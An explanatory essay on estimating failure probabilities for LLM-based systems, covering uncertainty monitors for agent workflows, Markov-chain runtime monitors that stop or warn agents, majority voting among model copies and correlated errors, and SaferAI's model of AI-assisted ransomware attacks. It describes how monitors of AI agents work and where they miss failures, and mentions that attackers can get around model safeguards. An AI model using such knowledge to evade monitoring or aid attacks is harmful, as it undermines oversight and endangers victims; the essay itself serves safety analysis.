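One Bayesian network of this type monitors a team of agents that does actuarial work. The agents prepare the data, build a model of insurance claims, review it and explain the results, while a central hub coordinates them. The software averages the log-probabilities of each agent's output tokens, calibrates the average into a confidence for the agent's task, and enters this into the network. The developers explicitly avoid treating log-probabilities as the chance of success. The agents matched the performance of the baseline actuarial model, but this does not show whether the uncertainty score is accurate.

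The developers also ran the workflow on 20 altered datasets with, for example, missing rows or corrupted claim counts. All 20 uncertainty scores fell between 0.554 and 0.614. Six types of alteration came in a mild and a severe version:

| Alteration | Uncertainty, mild version | Uncertainty, severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 0.587 | 0.574 |
| Missing rows | 0.573 | 0.586 |
| Missing columns | 0.603 | 0.574 |
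| Added rows | 0.556 | 0.554 |
| Corrupted claim counts | 0.608 | 0.607 |
| Fairness test | 0.590 | 0.614 |

In four of the six pairs, the severe version got the lower score. The severe corruption of claim counts shifted their average four times as far as the mild one, yet the scores were almost identical. This may not be an error, since the agents may have noticed and repaired the damage. In that case, the scores need to be checked against the quality of the finished models. A score of 0.6 can't be read as a 60% failure rate until someone has counted how many such runs fail.

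The developers suggest a more modest use: comparing each run's scores with those of normal runs and sending the outliers to a person. They describe the network as a monitor, not as proof that an output is correct. The network also leaves out revision loops. When the reviewing agent sends work back, the hub handles the revision and the network uses only the final accepted version, so a result that took five attempts can look the same as one that passed on the first.

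### An OR gate for question answering

*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The pipeline has a planner, an evaluator and a generator, and the network joins these three stages with an OR gate. The uncertainty signals come from semantic divergence, which measures how far texts differ in meaning, and from the generator's estimate of the probability that its answer is true.

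The tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano, both well behind current models, on two public benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that don't state the reasoning steps needed. The network separated right answers from wrong ones better on HotpotQA, and its probabilities were closer to the observed results there. On StrategyQA, it overestimated the chance of failure. The planner's and evaluator's signals were worse than guessing on that benchmark, but the OR gate gave them the same weight as the generator's.

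A small example shows how an OR gate exaggerates. Suppose the planner and evaluator each signal a 30% chance of trouble and the generator 20%. If the signals are independent, the gate gives

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 60.8%.

Donaldson and colleagues propose a noisy-OR gate, which weights each input by how often a problem there causes a failure. If a tenth of the planner's and evaluator's problems cause a failure, and all of the generator's do, the failure probability is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.8 = 24.7%. The weights have to come from labelled runs, which calibration also requires.

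They attribute the better results on HotpotQA to uncertainty that builds up over several reasoning steps. A simpler explanation for the better calibration is that the models were right much less often on HotpotQA, and a gate that always leans towards predicting failure will look better calibrated where failure is common. A constant failure estimate of 60% is 40 points too high when 20% of answers are wrong and exactly right when 60% are. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing the network with a constant estimate set to each benchmark's failure rate.

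Donaldson and colleagues argue that a bias towards predicting failure may suit safety-critical work, where a missed error does more harm than a needless warning. This is reasonable for an alarm, but a fault tree needs unbiased probabilities, because overestimating one part's failure probability can divert money from the part that fails most.

### Does modelling each step help?

The question-answering study compares its method with *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025), which splits the uncertainty at each step into the part that belongs to the current decision and the part inherited from earlier ones. It estimates both parts by sampling several possible decisions at each step, picking one, and sampling again from there until the task ends. If the earlier samples differ widely in meaning, the current step inherits more uncertainty. *UProp* beat methods designed for single answers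 by 2.3% to 11% in AUROC. On StrategyQA it also beat the network by Donaldson and colleagues, except with GPT-4.1-Nano.

Duan and colleagues note that when all of a step's samples agree, the method passes no uncertainty on to later steps. If a model makes the same early mistake every time, that mistake therefore adds no uncertainty to the later steps, even though the run has already failed. Like Qwen's ten identical readings of the same three pages, this kind of failure can be detected only by checking against an answer key.

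Other tests are less favourable to step-by-step propagation. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) took the length-normalised score of each action and combined them as the square root of

(1/N) × Σ (Wₙ × Uₙ)²,

where Uₙ is the uncertainty of step n and Wₙ its weight. Learned weights beat equal weights in only 7 of 15 test settings, and no version beat the best simple score in any of them. The comparison is demanding, because the researchers picked the best simple score for each setting with hindsight. They also had only the text of the actions and not the reasoning behind them, so they do not count the result against the method that inspired the test.

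Lin and colleagues asked four models for their confidence during runs of up to 50 steps. The models' answers did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs, when there is usually the most to undo.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) learns the link between confidence and success from features of the whole run instead of using a step-by-step model. Lin and colleagues think such a direct approach may be preferable when a team has enough labelled runs. But it gives one probability for the whole system, so it doesn't show engineers which part to improve, as a fault tree is supposed to.

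### Learning a risk model from traces

Execution traces can be used to estimate failure probability without querying the model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's run as a series of moves between a small number of states and counts how often each move occurs.

An expert first defines the unsafe condition. In their household example it is a fork inside a microwave that is switched on. This involves two true-or-false facts, whether the fork is inside and whether the microwave is on, which gives four states. The software converts each recorded run into a sequence of these states and estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

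(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ the number of all moves from i, and kᵢ the number of moves from i that are physically possible. The added 1 prevents the software from treating a possible move as impossible because nobody has seen it yet. After 30 recorded moves from a state with three possible successors, a move that never occurred gets 1/33, or 3%.

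The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent starting with the fork outside puts it in the microwave 20% of the time and otherwise finishes safely. Once the fork is inside, the agent turns the microwave on 25% of the time, takes the fork out again 50% of the time and finishes safely 25% of the time. If *a* is the risk at the start and *b* the risk with the fork inside, then

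a = 0.2 × b and b = 0.25 + 0.5 × a,

which gives a = 5.6% and b = 27.8%. The monitor can step in when the fork goes in and the risk jumps. Unlike an ordinary fault tree, the chain can handle an agent that goes back and repeats a step. It does need an end state or a time limit, because an agent that can always reach the unsafe state and never stops will get there eventually.

Wang and colleagues bound the error from limited data. If the software has recorded enough moves from every state, the calculated risk is within ε of the true risk with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For four states, 95% confidence and an error of at most ten percentage points, their formula requires up to about 300 moves from each state. This assumes that small errors in single moves do not grow when the software combines them. If they grow threefold, the requirement rises ninefold, to about 2,700 moves. Rare states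 require many runs. An agent that enters a state once in 20 runs would need about 6,000 runs to supply 300 moves from it.

The bound holds only if the chain models the agent correctly, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent is more likely to forget the fork after an interruption, but the states do not record interruptions, more data will not correct the estimate. The traces must also match the operational profile. The method samples all inputs equally often by default, but a team that knows its real mix of demands can use that instead.

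They tested the monitor on household agents:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | | |
| Stops the agent, threshold 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Stops the agent, threshold 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stops the agent, threshold 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Warns the agent, threshold 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

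The last two columns compare each row with the runs that had no monitor. At the strictest threshold, the monitor stopped about 87% of runs. Stopping the same share at random would have left 5.3% unsafe and 7.7% completed, so the risk estimates carry some information, but not much. Warning the agent worked much better than stopping it at the same threshold, because the agent could change its plan and still finish. Warnings also change the behaviour that the chain describes, so the team would have to collect new traces with warnings on.

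In simulated driving, the monitor detected every violation and gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds in advance. The scenarios were chosen because they led to violations, so the detection rate does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt a safe journey. In one left-turn test, the chain gave a slow car a 47% risk of collision with nobody in the way and 57% with another road user ahead. Wang and colleagues call such probabilities well calibrated. It makes sense that the second risk is higher, but the 47% is calibrated only if about 47 in 100 runs from the first state end in a collision. Even then, it would be the risk in a stress test, not on an ordinary road.

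### One value per node

Tunctürk and colleagues make three criticisms of earlier networks that carry confidence through a workflow. These networks give each node a single value, model the rule that combines the agents' outputs as unable to fail, and use a benchmark in place of the operational profile. Two of the critics, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, also co-wrote the question-answering study.

A single failure probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In the two-stage example, suppose the search finds the right passage in 95% of tests. The network then gives a failure probability of 8.75%, whether the tests covered 20 demands or 1,000. With a 95% confidence interval for the search, the result ranges from 5.7% to 22.7% after 20 demands and from 7.9% to 9.9% after 1,000. The hazard study's ranges, taken from test counts, were meant to show this kind of difference, but they leave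 out sampling error.

Leaving out the combination rule matters most where software chooses between versions. If the hub in the actuarial workflow sometimes accepts a wrong draft, the workflow's failure rate can't fall below the rate of those errors, as with the voter in the hazard study. The OR gate in the question-answering network is itself a doubtful assumption, and Donaldson and colleagues name it as the first thing to improve.

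They also concede that benchmark results may not carry over to their intended use, which is planning maintenance for offshore wind farms. They expect the signals to behave differently on technical documents than on Wikipedia. Tunctürk and colleagues did not fully solve this problem either, since they declared their operational profile without a usage log. The actuarial tests have the same gap, because the 20 altered datasets come with no estimate of how often insurers encounter such data.

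The criticisms matter less if the network serves only as an alarm, because an alarm has to rank demands by risk but does not need exact probabilities. To estimate a failure probability, a team could sort tested demands into bands by confidence and count the failures in each band. If 2% of high-confidence answers and 30% of low-confidence answers are wrong, and 20% of demands fall in the low band, the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 7.6%. The team could get the share of demands in each band from the usage log without an answer key, which was not possible with the hazard study's grouping by number of hazard statements. If the low band grows to 40%, the estimate rises to 13.2%, provided the failure rate within each band stays the same. The team would have to keep checking a sample of answers to know whether those rates have changed.

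## Voting among copies and independently generated programs

A team that cannot tell which answers are wrong can run the same step several times and keep the majority answer. This removes most errors under the right conditions, mainly that the copies fail independently. Researchers tested that assumption for human programmers in the 1980s and for language models in 2026.

### Five copies of one step

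Suppose that a language model errs on 5% of steps, and that five copies do each step and vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least three copies are wrong. If the copies fail independently, the probability of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which three or four copies fail. Like the formula for the three-model vote, this one is slightly pessimistic, because wrong copies may give different answers.

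Now assume a beta factor of 10%, with a shared cause that defeats all five copies at once. The shared cause strikes on 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of steps. Each copy's remaining failure probability is (0.05 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005) = 4.52%, which gives a wrong majority on 0.086% of steps. Together,

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00086 = 0.00586,

or 0.59%. About 85% of that comes from the shared cause. Thirteen copies would lower the figure only to 0.50%, since extra copies do nothing about a cause that defeats them all. Voting still makes the step more than eight times as reliable as a single copy, but the remaining errors are mostly unanimous, so a split vote gives no warning of them.

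Copies can also fail together simply because some steps are harder than others. In the next table a single copy always errs on 5% of steps overall, but the errors fall only on the hard ones, where the copies fail independently of each other:

| Share of steps that are hard | Error rate on hard steps | Wrong majority of five, all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.12% |
| 25% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
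| 6.25% | 80% | 5.9% |

Voting does not change the error rate in the third row and raises it in the last. An engineer therefore cannot predict the effect of voting from the average error rate of one copy.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) made the strongest claim for voting. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system splits a job into small actions and gives each action to five copies, which can run on different models. Software groups answers with similar meanings, and a language model picks the best answer from the largest group. If no group has 60% of the votes, the system adds copies, up to 13.

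They describe an evaluation on invoices, customer support tickets and contracts, with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash as the cheap models. The reported rates, however, come from the formula above. In an appendix, Patel and colleagues explain that the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", with 5% as the error rate of one copy. The formula does not reproduce all of them:

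| Copies | Defects per million, as reported | Formula, independent copies | With a beta factor of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 | 5,859 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 | 5,020 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 5,001 |

The reported 3.4 defects per million is the Six Sigma limit. Thirteen is the smallest odd number of copies that meets it, since 11 copies give 5.8. Patel and colleagues do not say how many actions they tested. Showing a rate below 3.4 per million with 95% confidence would take about 880,000 independent actions with no errors.

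Running 13 copies only after a doubtful vote is also weaker than running 13 every time. Under the published rule, three matching answers out of five reach the 60% threshold, so the system accepts them even if they are wrong. Elsewhere Patel and colleagues treat a 3–2 split as doubtful. Even under that stricter rule, the system would accept a wrong answer without running more copies if four or five copies agreed on it. At least four copies would be wrong on 30 actions per million, nine times the Six Sigma limit.

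About 11% of actions had a contested vote, a figure that does appear to come from running the system. Under the model's assumption of independent errors at 5%, two or more of five copies would be wrong on only 2.3% of actions. An error rate of about 12% would explain the 11%, and five copies would then give a wrong majority on 1.4% of actions. Other explanations are possible, such as software that counts two wordings of the same answer as different answers. An engineer should find the cause before using 5% as an input.

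Patel and colleagues do consider correlation. They report a correlation between copies' errors of 0.42 for one model, 0.18 when they vary its randomness setting, and 0.08 across model families. Their own upper limit on the system's error rate is

(1 − ρ) × (error rate with independent copies) + ρ × p,

where ρ is the correlation and p the error rate of one copy. With ρ = 0.08 and 13 copies this gives 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million, nearly 1,200 times the headline figure. They nevertheless conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, because their formula for the largest tolerable correlation gives one minus the right value. Solved correctly, the limit allows a correlation of about 0.00005 for 13 copies. For 11 copies, the case they use as their example, it allows none, because independent errors alone exceed the limit.

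They also calculate, mistakenly, that a workflow of 29,400 actions would finish without error 99.99% of the time. At 3.4 defects per million, it would do so about 90% of the time, and the 99.99% figure holds for a workflow of 29 actions. The model assumes that the voting software, which groups and picks answers, never fails. Errors in that software limit the reliability of any such system, as they did in the chemical hazard pipeline.

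### Programs written by separate teams

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978 to make ordinary software more reliable. Separate teams write programs to one specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority output. The gain in reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes.

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if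 they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some shared mistakes came from the mathematics of the task. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that reliability might be lower than independence predicts, not that the method was useless, and they limited the result to this one problem. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A later experiment with better training and a more stable specification found far fewer shared failures.

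In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they drew the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

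Voting still lowered the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single programs would average 173 failures. A program with that program's failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 tests and almost none of passing 1,000, so a longer entrance test would have brought much of the same benefit. If two of the three programs shared the geometric mistake, the vote failed 419 times, no better than either of them alone.

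### Two large tests of generated programs

Two studies from July 2026 used far more programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many problems. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) covered three and compared the models' programs with thousands written by people.

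| | Nogueira and colleagues | Almeida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 224 from programming contests | 3 from programming contests |
| Models | 12 | 14 |
| Languages | Python, C++, Java, C, Rust | C, C++, Java, Pascal |
| Programs generated | about 201,600 | 74,400 |
| Programs kept after screening | 59% | 40,500 |
| Form of redundancy | Majority of three or five | Pair that fails only if both programs fail |

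Nogueira and colleagues measured overlap by comparing the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. Sharing all three is 3.0 standard deviations above that. The average pair was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. On ordinary inputs, about two-thirds of pairs overlapped by more than chance could plausibly explain. The baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the overlap reflects difficult tests rather than similar reasoning, but shared failures make voting less effective in either case.

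A single program had an average reliability of 0.88, meaning the chance that it passed every test for its problem. A majority of three reached 0.90 and a majority of five 0.91. Five programs therefore cut the failure rate from 12% to 9%, where independent failures would have cut it to about 5%. Nogueira and colleagues put the share of the possible gain at 44%, and at 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly at all. (The 0.88 depends on how one averages: the published shares imply that 68% of all the programs that passed screening were fully correct.)

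No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, and its strongest pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. The team read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs with different failure patterns could share the same mistake. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they judged a grid by totals such as its size and ignored how its values were arranged.

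Almeida and colleagues report much larger gains, partly because they study pairs that fail only when both programs fail, which is a more forgiving design. Such a pair needs a safe response when the programs disagree, such as stopping the machine. They express the gain as the failure probability of one program divided by that of a pair. For programs that fail one test in 100,000 on average on the problem *Factors and Factorials*, this ratio was 1,206 for pairs written by models and 2,093 for pairs written by people.

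Those ratios mostly reflect the size of the pools. Suppose a pool of N programs contains one faulty program, which fails a fraction f of tests. A program drawn at random fails with probability f / N. A pair fails only if both draws pick the faulty program, so it fails with probability f / N². The ratio of the first probability to the second is N. For this problem, the models wrote 1,205 error-free programs and people wrote 2,091. One faulty program in the first pool and two in the second, failing on different tests, would reproduce both ratios. The ratios therefore give almost no information about whether two different faulty programs fail on the same tests.

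The results for whole pools of programs are more useful, though they show smaller gains. Among models with an adjustable randomness setting, pairing two programs cut the failure probability by a factor of at most 3.5 on one problem and 4.7 on another, and by about 1.15 on *Factors and Factorials*, where the required output format may have caused problems for the models. Pairing a model's program with a person's gave factors of 2.3, 15.2 and 8.2 on the same three problems. Some of that advantage may come from the human program being better, but people's and models' programs also failed on different inputs. On the first problem, human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, and programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time on the same tests. Some mixed pairs did better than independence predicts, because one program tended to succeed where the other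 failed.

Studies disagree on whether better models share more errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models, but earlier work cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models have more correlated errors. The models in both July studies are behind the current best, so the exact overlap will have changed.

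### Where voting works

Voting can work extremely well when errors are rare, scattered slips. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to the model made each move, and the system accepted a move once it led every alternative by three votes. If a copy is right with probability p and a single wrong move competes with the right one, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

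pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of three votes gives about one wrong move in a billion. The system made no errors. If each move counts as an independent demand, this result supports a failure rate below 2.9 per million, while the Six Sigma claim lacks this kind of evidence.

Meyerson and colleagues prepared for correlated errors by first measuring the error rate on sampled moves. Two runs over 10,000 moves never failed on the same move. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because such answers tended to go wrong on the same moves. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. The prompt contained the full strategy for the puzzle, so each call only had to carry out one instruction.

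The method worked poorly on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a few moves are much harder than the rest. According to *LEAD* (2026), more votes did not help there because the model kept choosing the same wrong move, as in the last row of the table of hard steps. Wrong answers also coincide on knowledge questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

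Models from different suppliers can also make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Together, their nine votes carried as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

### Evidence for an AND gate

An AND gate suits a design in which one correct copy is enough to prevent the failure. A majority vote among five copies needs a voting gate that signals failure when at least three copies fail. Either gate gives a wrong result if an engineer enters a separate failure rate for each copy but the copies fail together.

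The most direct evidence comes from testing the copies and the voter together. The owner runs all the copies on the same demands, drawn from the operational profile and with known answers, and counts how often the vote is wrong. That rate includes the voter's mistakes and can enter the fault tree as one basic event. For five copies that each err 5% of the time, 1,000 demands should produce about one wrong majority if the copies are independent and about six with a beta factor of 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.12%, the owner would need about 2,600 demands without a wrong majority.

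Counting pairs of copies that fail on the same demand gives an earlier sign of dependence. Five copies form ten pairs, so over 1,000 demands independent copies should produce about 25 such joint failures, against about 70 with the 10% beta factor. The owner should also sort the demands by difficulty, since a good average can hide a few kinds of demand on which most copies fail. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a statistical model of the dependence, fitted to the votes of 28 models on four tasks. It predicted losses on new items and could be used to choose how many votes to require when wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting one.

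Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. An owner who has tested a system on 2,600 demands can defend a failure rate of about 0.12%. A claim of 3.4 failures per million demands for the same system would rest almost entirely on the assumption that the copies share no errors.

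## Models of cyberattacks assisted by language models

Researchers have to combine historical data, benchmark scores and expert judgement to estimate how much harm a language model's help could add to cyberattacks. They cannot launch thousands of ransomware attacks on real companies, with and without that help, and count the successes. Direct measurement is possible for a voting system, because its owner can run it on 2,600 demands and count the wrong answers.

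In December 2025, SaferAI, which works on managing risks from AI, published a detailed attempt to model cyberattacks assisted by language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

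### The attack as top event

In the earlier examples, the top event was a failure of the system that contained the language model. Here the model does what its user wants, and the top event is a successful attack on somebody else. A more reliable model therefore makes the top event more likely, since the same reduction in coding mistakes that improves a coding assistant also helps an attacker.

The natural demand is one attempted attack, and no company's usage log shows how many of those there are. A yearly top event such as "at least one attack succeeds" would be useless, because the scenario described below already has about 128 successes a year without AI. Its probability would be practically 100% in every version of the model. SaferAI's team instead estimates the expected damage per year:

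groups × attempts per group × probability of success × damage per success.

Only the probability of success resembles a fault tree. The team calculates the total harm once for attackers without useful AI and again for attackers with it, and the difference is the added harm. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model, since determined users can still get around safeguards. To count the benefit of its safeguards, a developer would have to add a factor for the chance that they fail.

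### One scenario without AI

The team sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, and narrowed the possible combinations to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that were common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones. In their published example, a ransomware crew of about ten people steals data from companies with 75 to 250 employees, encrypts their systems and demands payment.

The baseline relies on a chain of rough estimates. The team starts with 200 crews of this size, then assumes that 40% attack companies of the chosen size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves nine crews, which the team rounds to ten. Three calculations of the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the team chose 200. The two higher figures are based on a 10% success rate, but the finished model gives 6.4%, which would raise them to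 about 550 and 625.

The team described the attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives. They modelled it as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They also considered a full attack tree, which works like a fault tree drawn from the attacker's side, but it would have required a specific network and far more estimates than experts could supply. Where a step has alternative methods, an OR gate joins them if the attacker can try them all. The team added a "CHOICE" gate for cases where trying one method rules out the others. If two methods work 40% and 30% of the time, the attacker succeeds 58% of the time under an OR gate but at most 40% under a CHOICE gate.

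Five steps of the example do most to limit the attacker:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.109.

These are getting in, running code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network and disrupting the company's systems. The remaining steps reduce the result to 6.4%. Each success costs the victim an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% pay an average of $550,000, and $650,000 in recovery. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

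10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues compared the model's ransom payments with outside data. Scaled up to all ransomware crews, the payments come to about $600 million a year, against a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the model's order of magnitude, but the scaling reuses the team's own guess at the number of crews. The check also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage.

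An attack chain in which every step must succeed has a single minimal cut set, so cut sets can't help a defender decide where to start. Halving the probability of any one step halves the probability that the whole attack succeeds. Defenders have to set priorities based on what each defence costs and which steps AI makes easier.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

The team linked each uncertain factor to one of two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions and lists how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. The team rejected most other benchmarks because they consist of multiple-choice questions or use a language model as the grader.

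The probability that the ransomware crew gets into a network shows the whole route from score to estimate:

1. **The score.** The best published agent on BountyBench, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, had found 5 of the 40 flaws (12.5%), with three attempts at each.
2. **The ranking.** BountyBench does not rank its tasks by difficulty, so a language model ranked 47 of them in four ways, and the team merged the lists. The five solved tasks were in positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113.
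3. **The level.** The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113. The team therefore treated the agent as one that solves the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The fourteenth task is called Paddle.
4. **The question.** Experts estimated how often the crew would get in if Paddle were the hardest task its AI could solve. They knew that the baseline was 60%.
5. **The answer.** The most likely value was 66%, with a range from 18% to 93%. For an AI that solves the hardest task, it was 77%, with a range from 25% to 92%.

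The third stage distorts the evidence. The real agent solved only two of the 14 easiest tasks, and three much harder ones. By the same rule, an agent that solved only the hardest task would count as solving the nine easiest. The question to the experts also describes an AI that solves such tasks more than nine times in ten, a much stricter standard than one success in three attempts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

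For Cybench, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 of the 42 tasks, and set the state-of-the-art level at the nineteenth task. These inputs date from October 2025, so the team's "state of the art" is more than a year old, and even then the BountyBench leaderboard had no results for the newest models. Models have improved a great deal since, and the estimates for an AI that solves nearly every task may now describe current models better. Once models reach that level, the benchmarks can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, and the calculation gives both the same risk.

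### The network and the sampling

The team put the factors into a Bayesian network. Arrows run from each benchmark to the factors linked to it, so a higher score can raise several steps at once. This captures part of the dependence between steps, because one capable model helps with many of them. Experts also estimate each step on the condition that the previous one succeeded. With B for the benchmark level, the probability of a successful attack is

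P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B) × …

This multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent, but it assumes that each step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, and that the experts estimated conditional probabilities. If they gave overall success rates instead, the true result could be anywhere up to 50%, the rate of the hardest step, because the same weakly defended companies might fail to stop any of the steps. The network also has no link between the number of crews and their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more crews.

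Software then draws 100,000 samples. For each sample, it picks an expert at random, takes a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Using one expert for the whole sample keeps a pessimistic expert's high estimates together. Probabilities follow a Beta distribution. Counts and costs follow a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m*, a highest value *b* and a mean of (a + 4m + b) / 6.

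### Human and simulated experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts followed a version of the Delphi method, in which they estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For the ransomware example alone, each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For every estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

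That was too much work to repeat for all nine scenarios, so the other eight rely on simulated experts. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked each for estimates. They used only one round because a second had not improved the answers in early trials. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

For the ransomware example, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their counts and costs were up to 70% lower. Total risk is the product of these quantities, so the gaps compound. If the simulated panel's figures for crews, attempts and damage were each half of the human panel's, its total would be an eighth as large. In some of the published results, the human panel's estimated increase in total risk is more than ten times the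 simulated panel's.

The human experts' estimates varied much more for counts and costs than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and a count has no ceiling. They disagreed about the ransom more than about most other attack steps, because they could not agree whether a model that is good at code would also be good at negotiating. The simulated experts kept returning to limits that AI cannot remove, such as well-separated networks and victims who refuse to pay. The human experts raised these limits too, but some thought that an AI able to solve the hardest tasks would almost never fail at the final step.

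The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but all five were the same model under different descriptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a stronger AI a lower chance of success. The humans made mistakes too. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

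The comparison for the AI of 2025 is also uneven. Human experts had not judged Paddle, so the team used a task called LibreChat for the human panel instead. LibreChat is 13th in the difficulty ranking according to the text, just below Paddle, but 16th according to the table of selected tasks. The human panel was judging a weaker AI than the simulated panel on Cybench and, if the table is right, a stronger one on BountyBench.

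### Results and their uncertainty

For the ransomware example, the simulated panel gave these most likely values, with ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| Factor | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves nearly every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
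| Getting in | 60% | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
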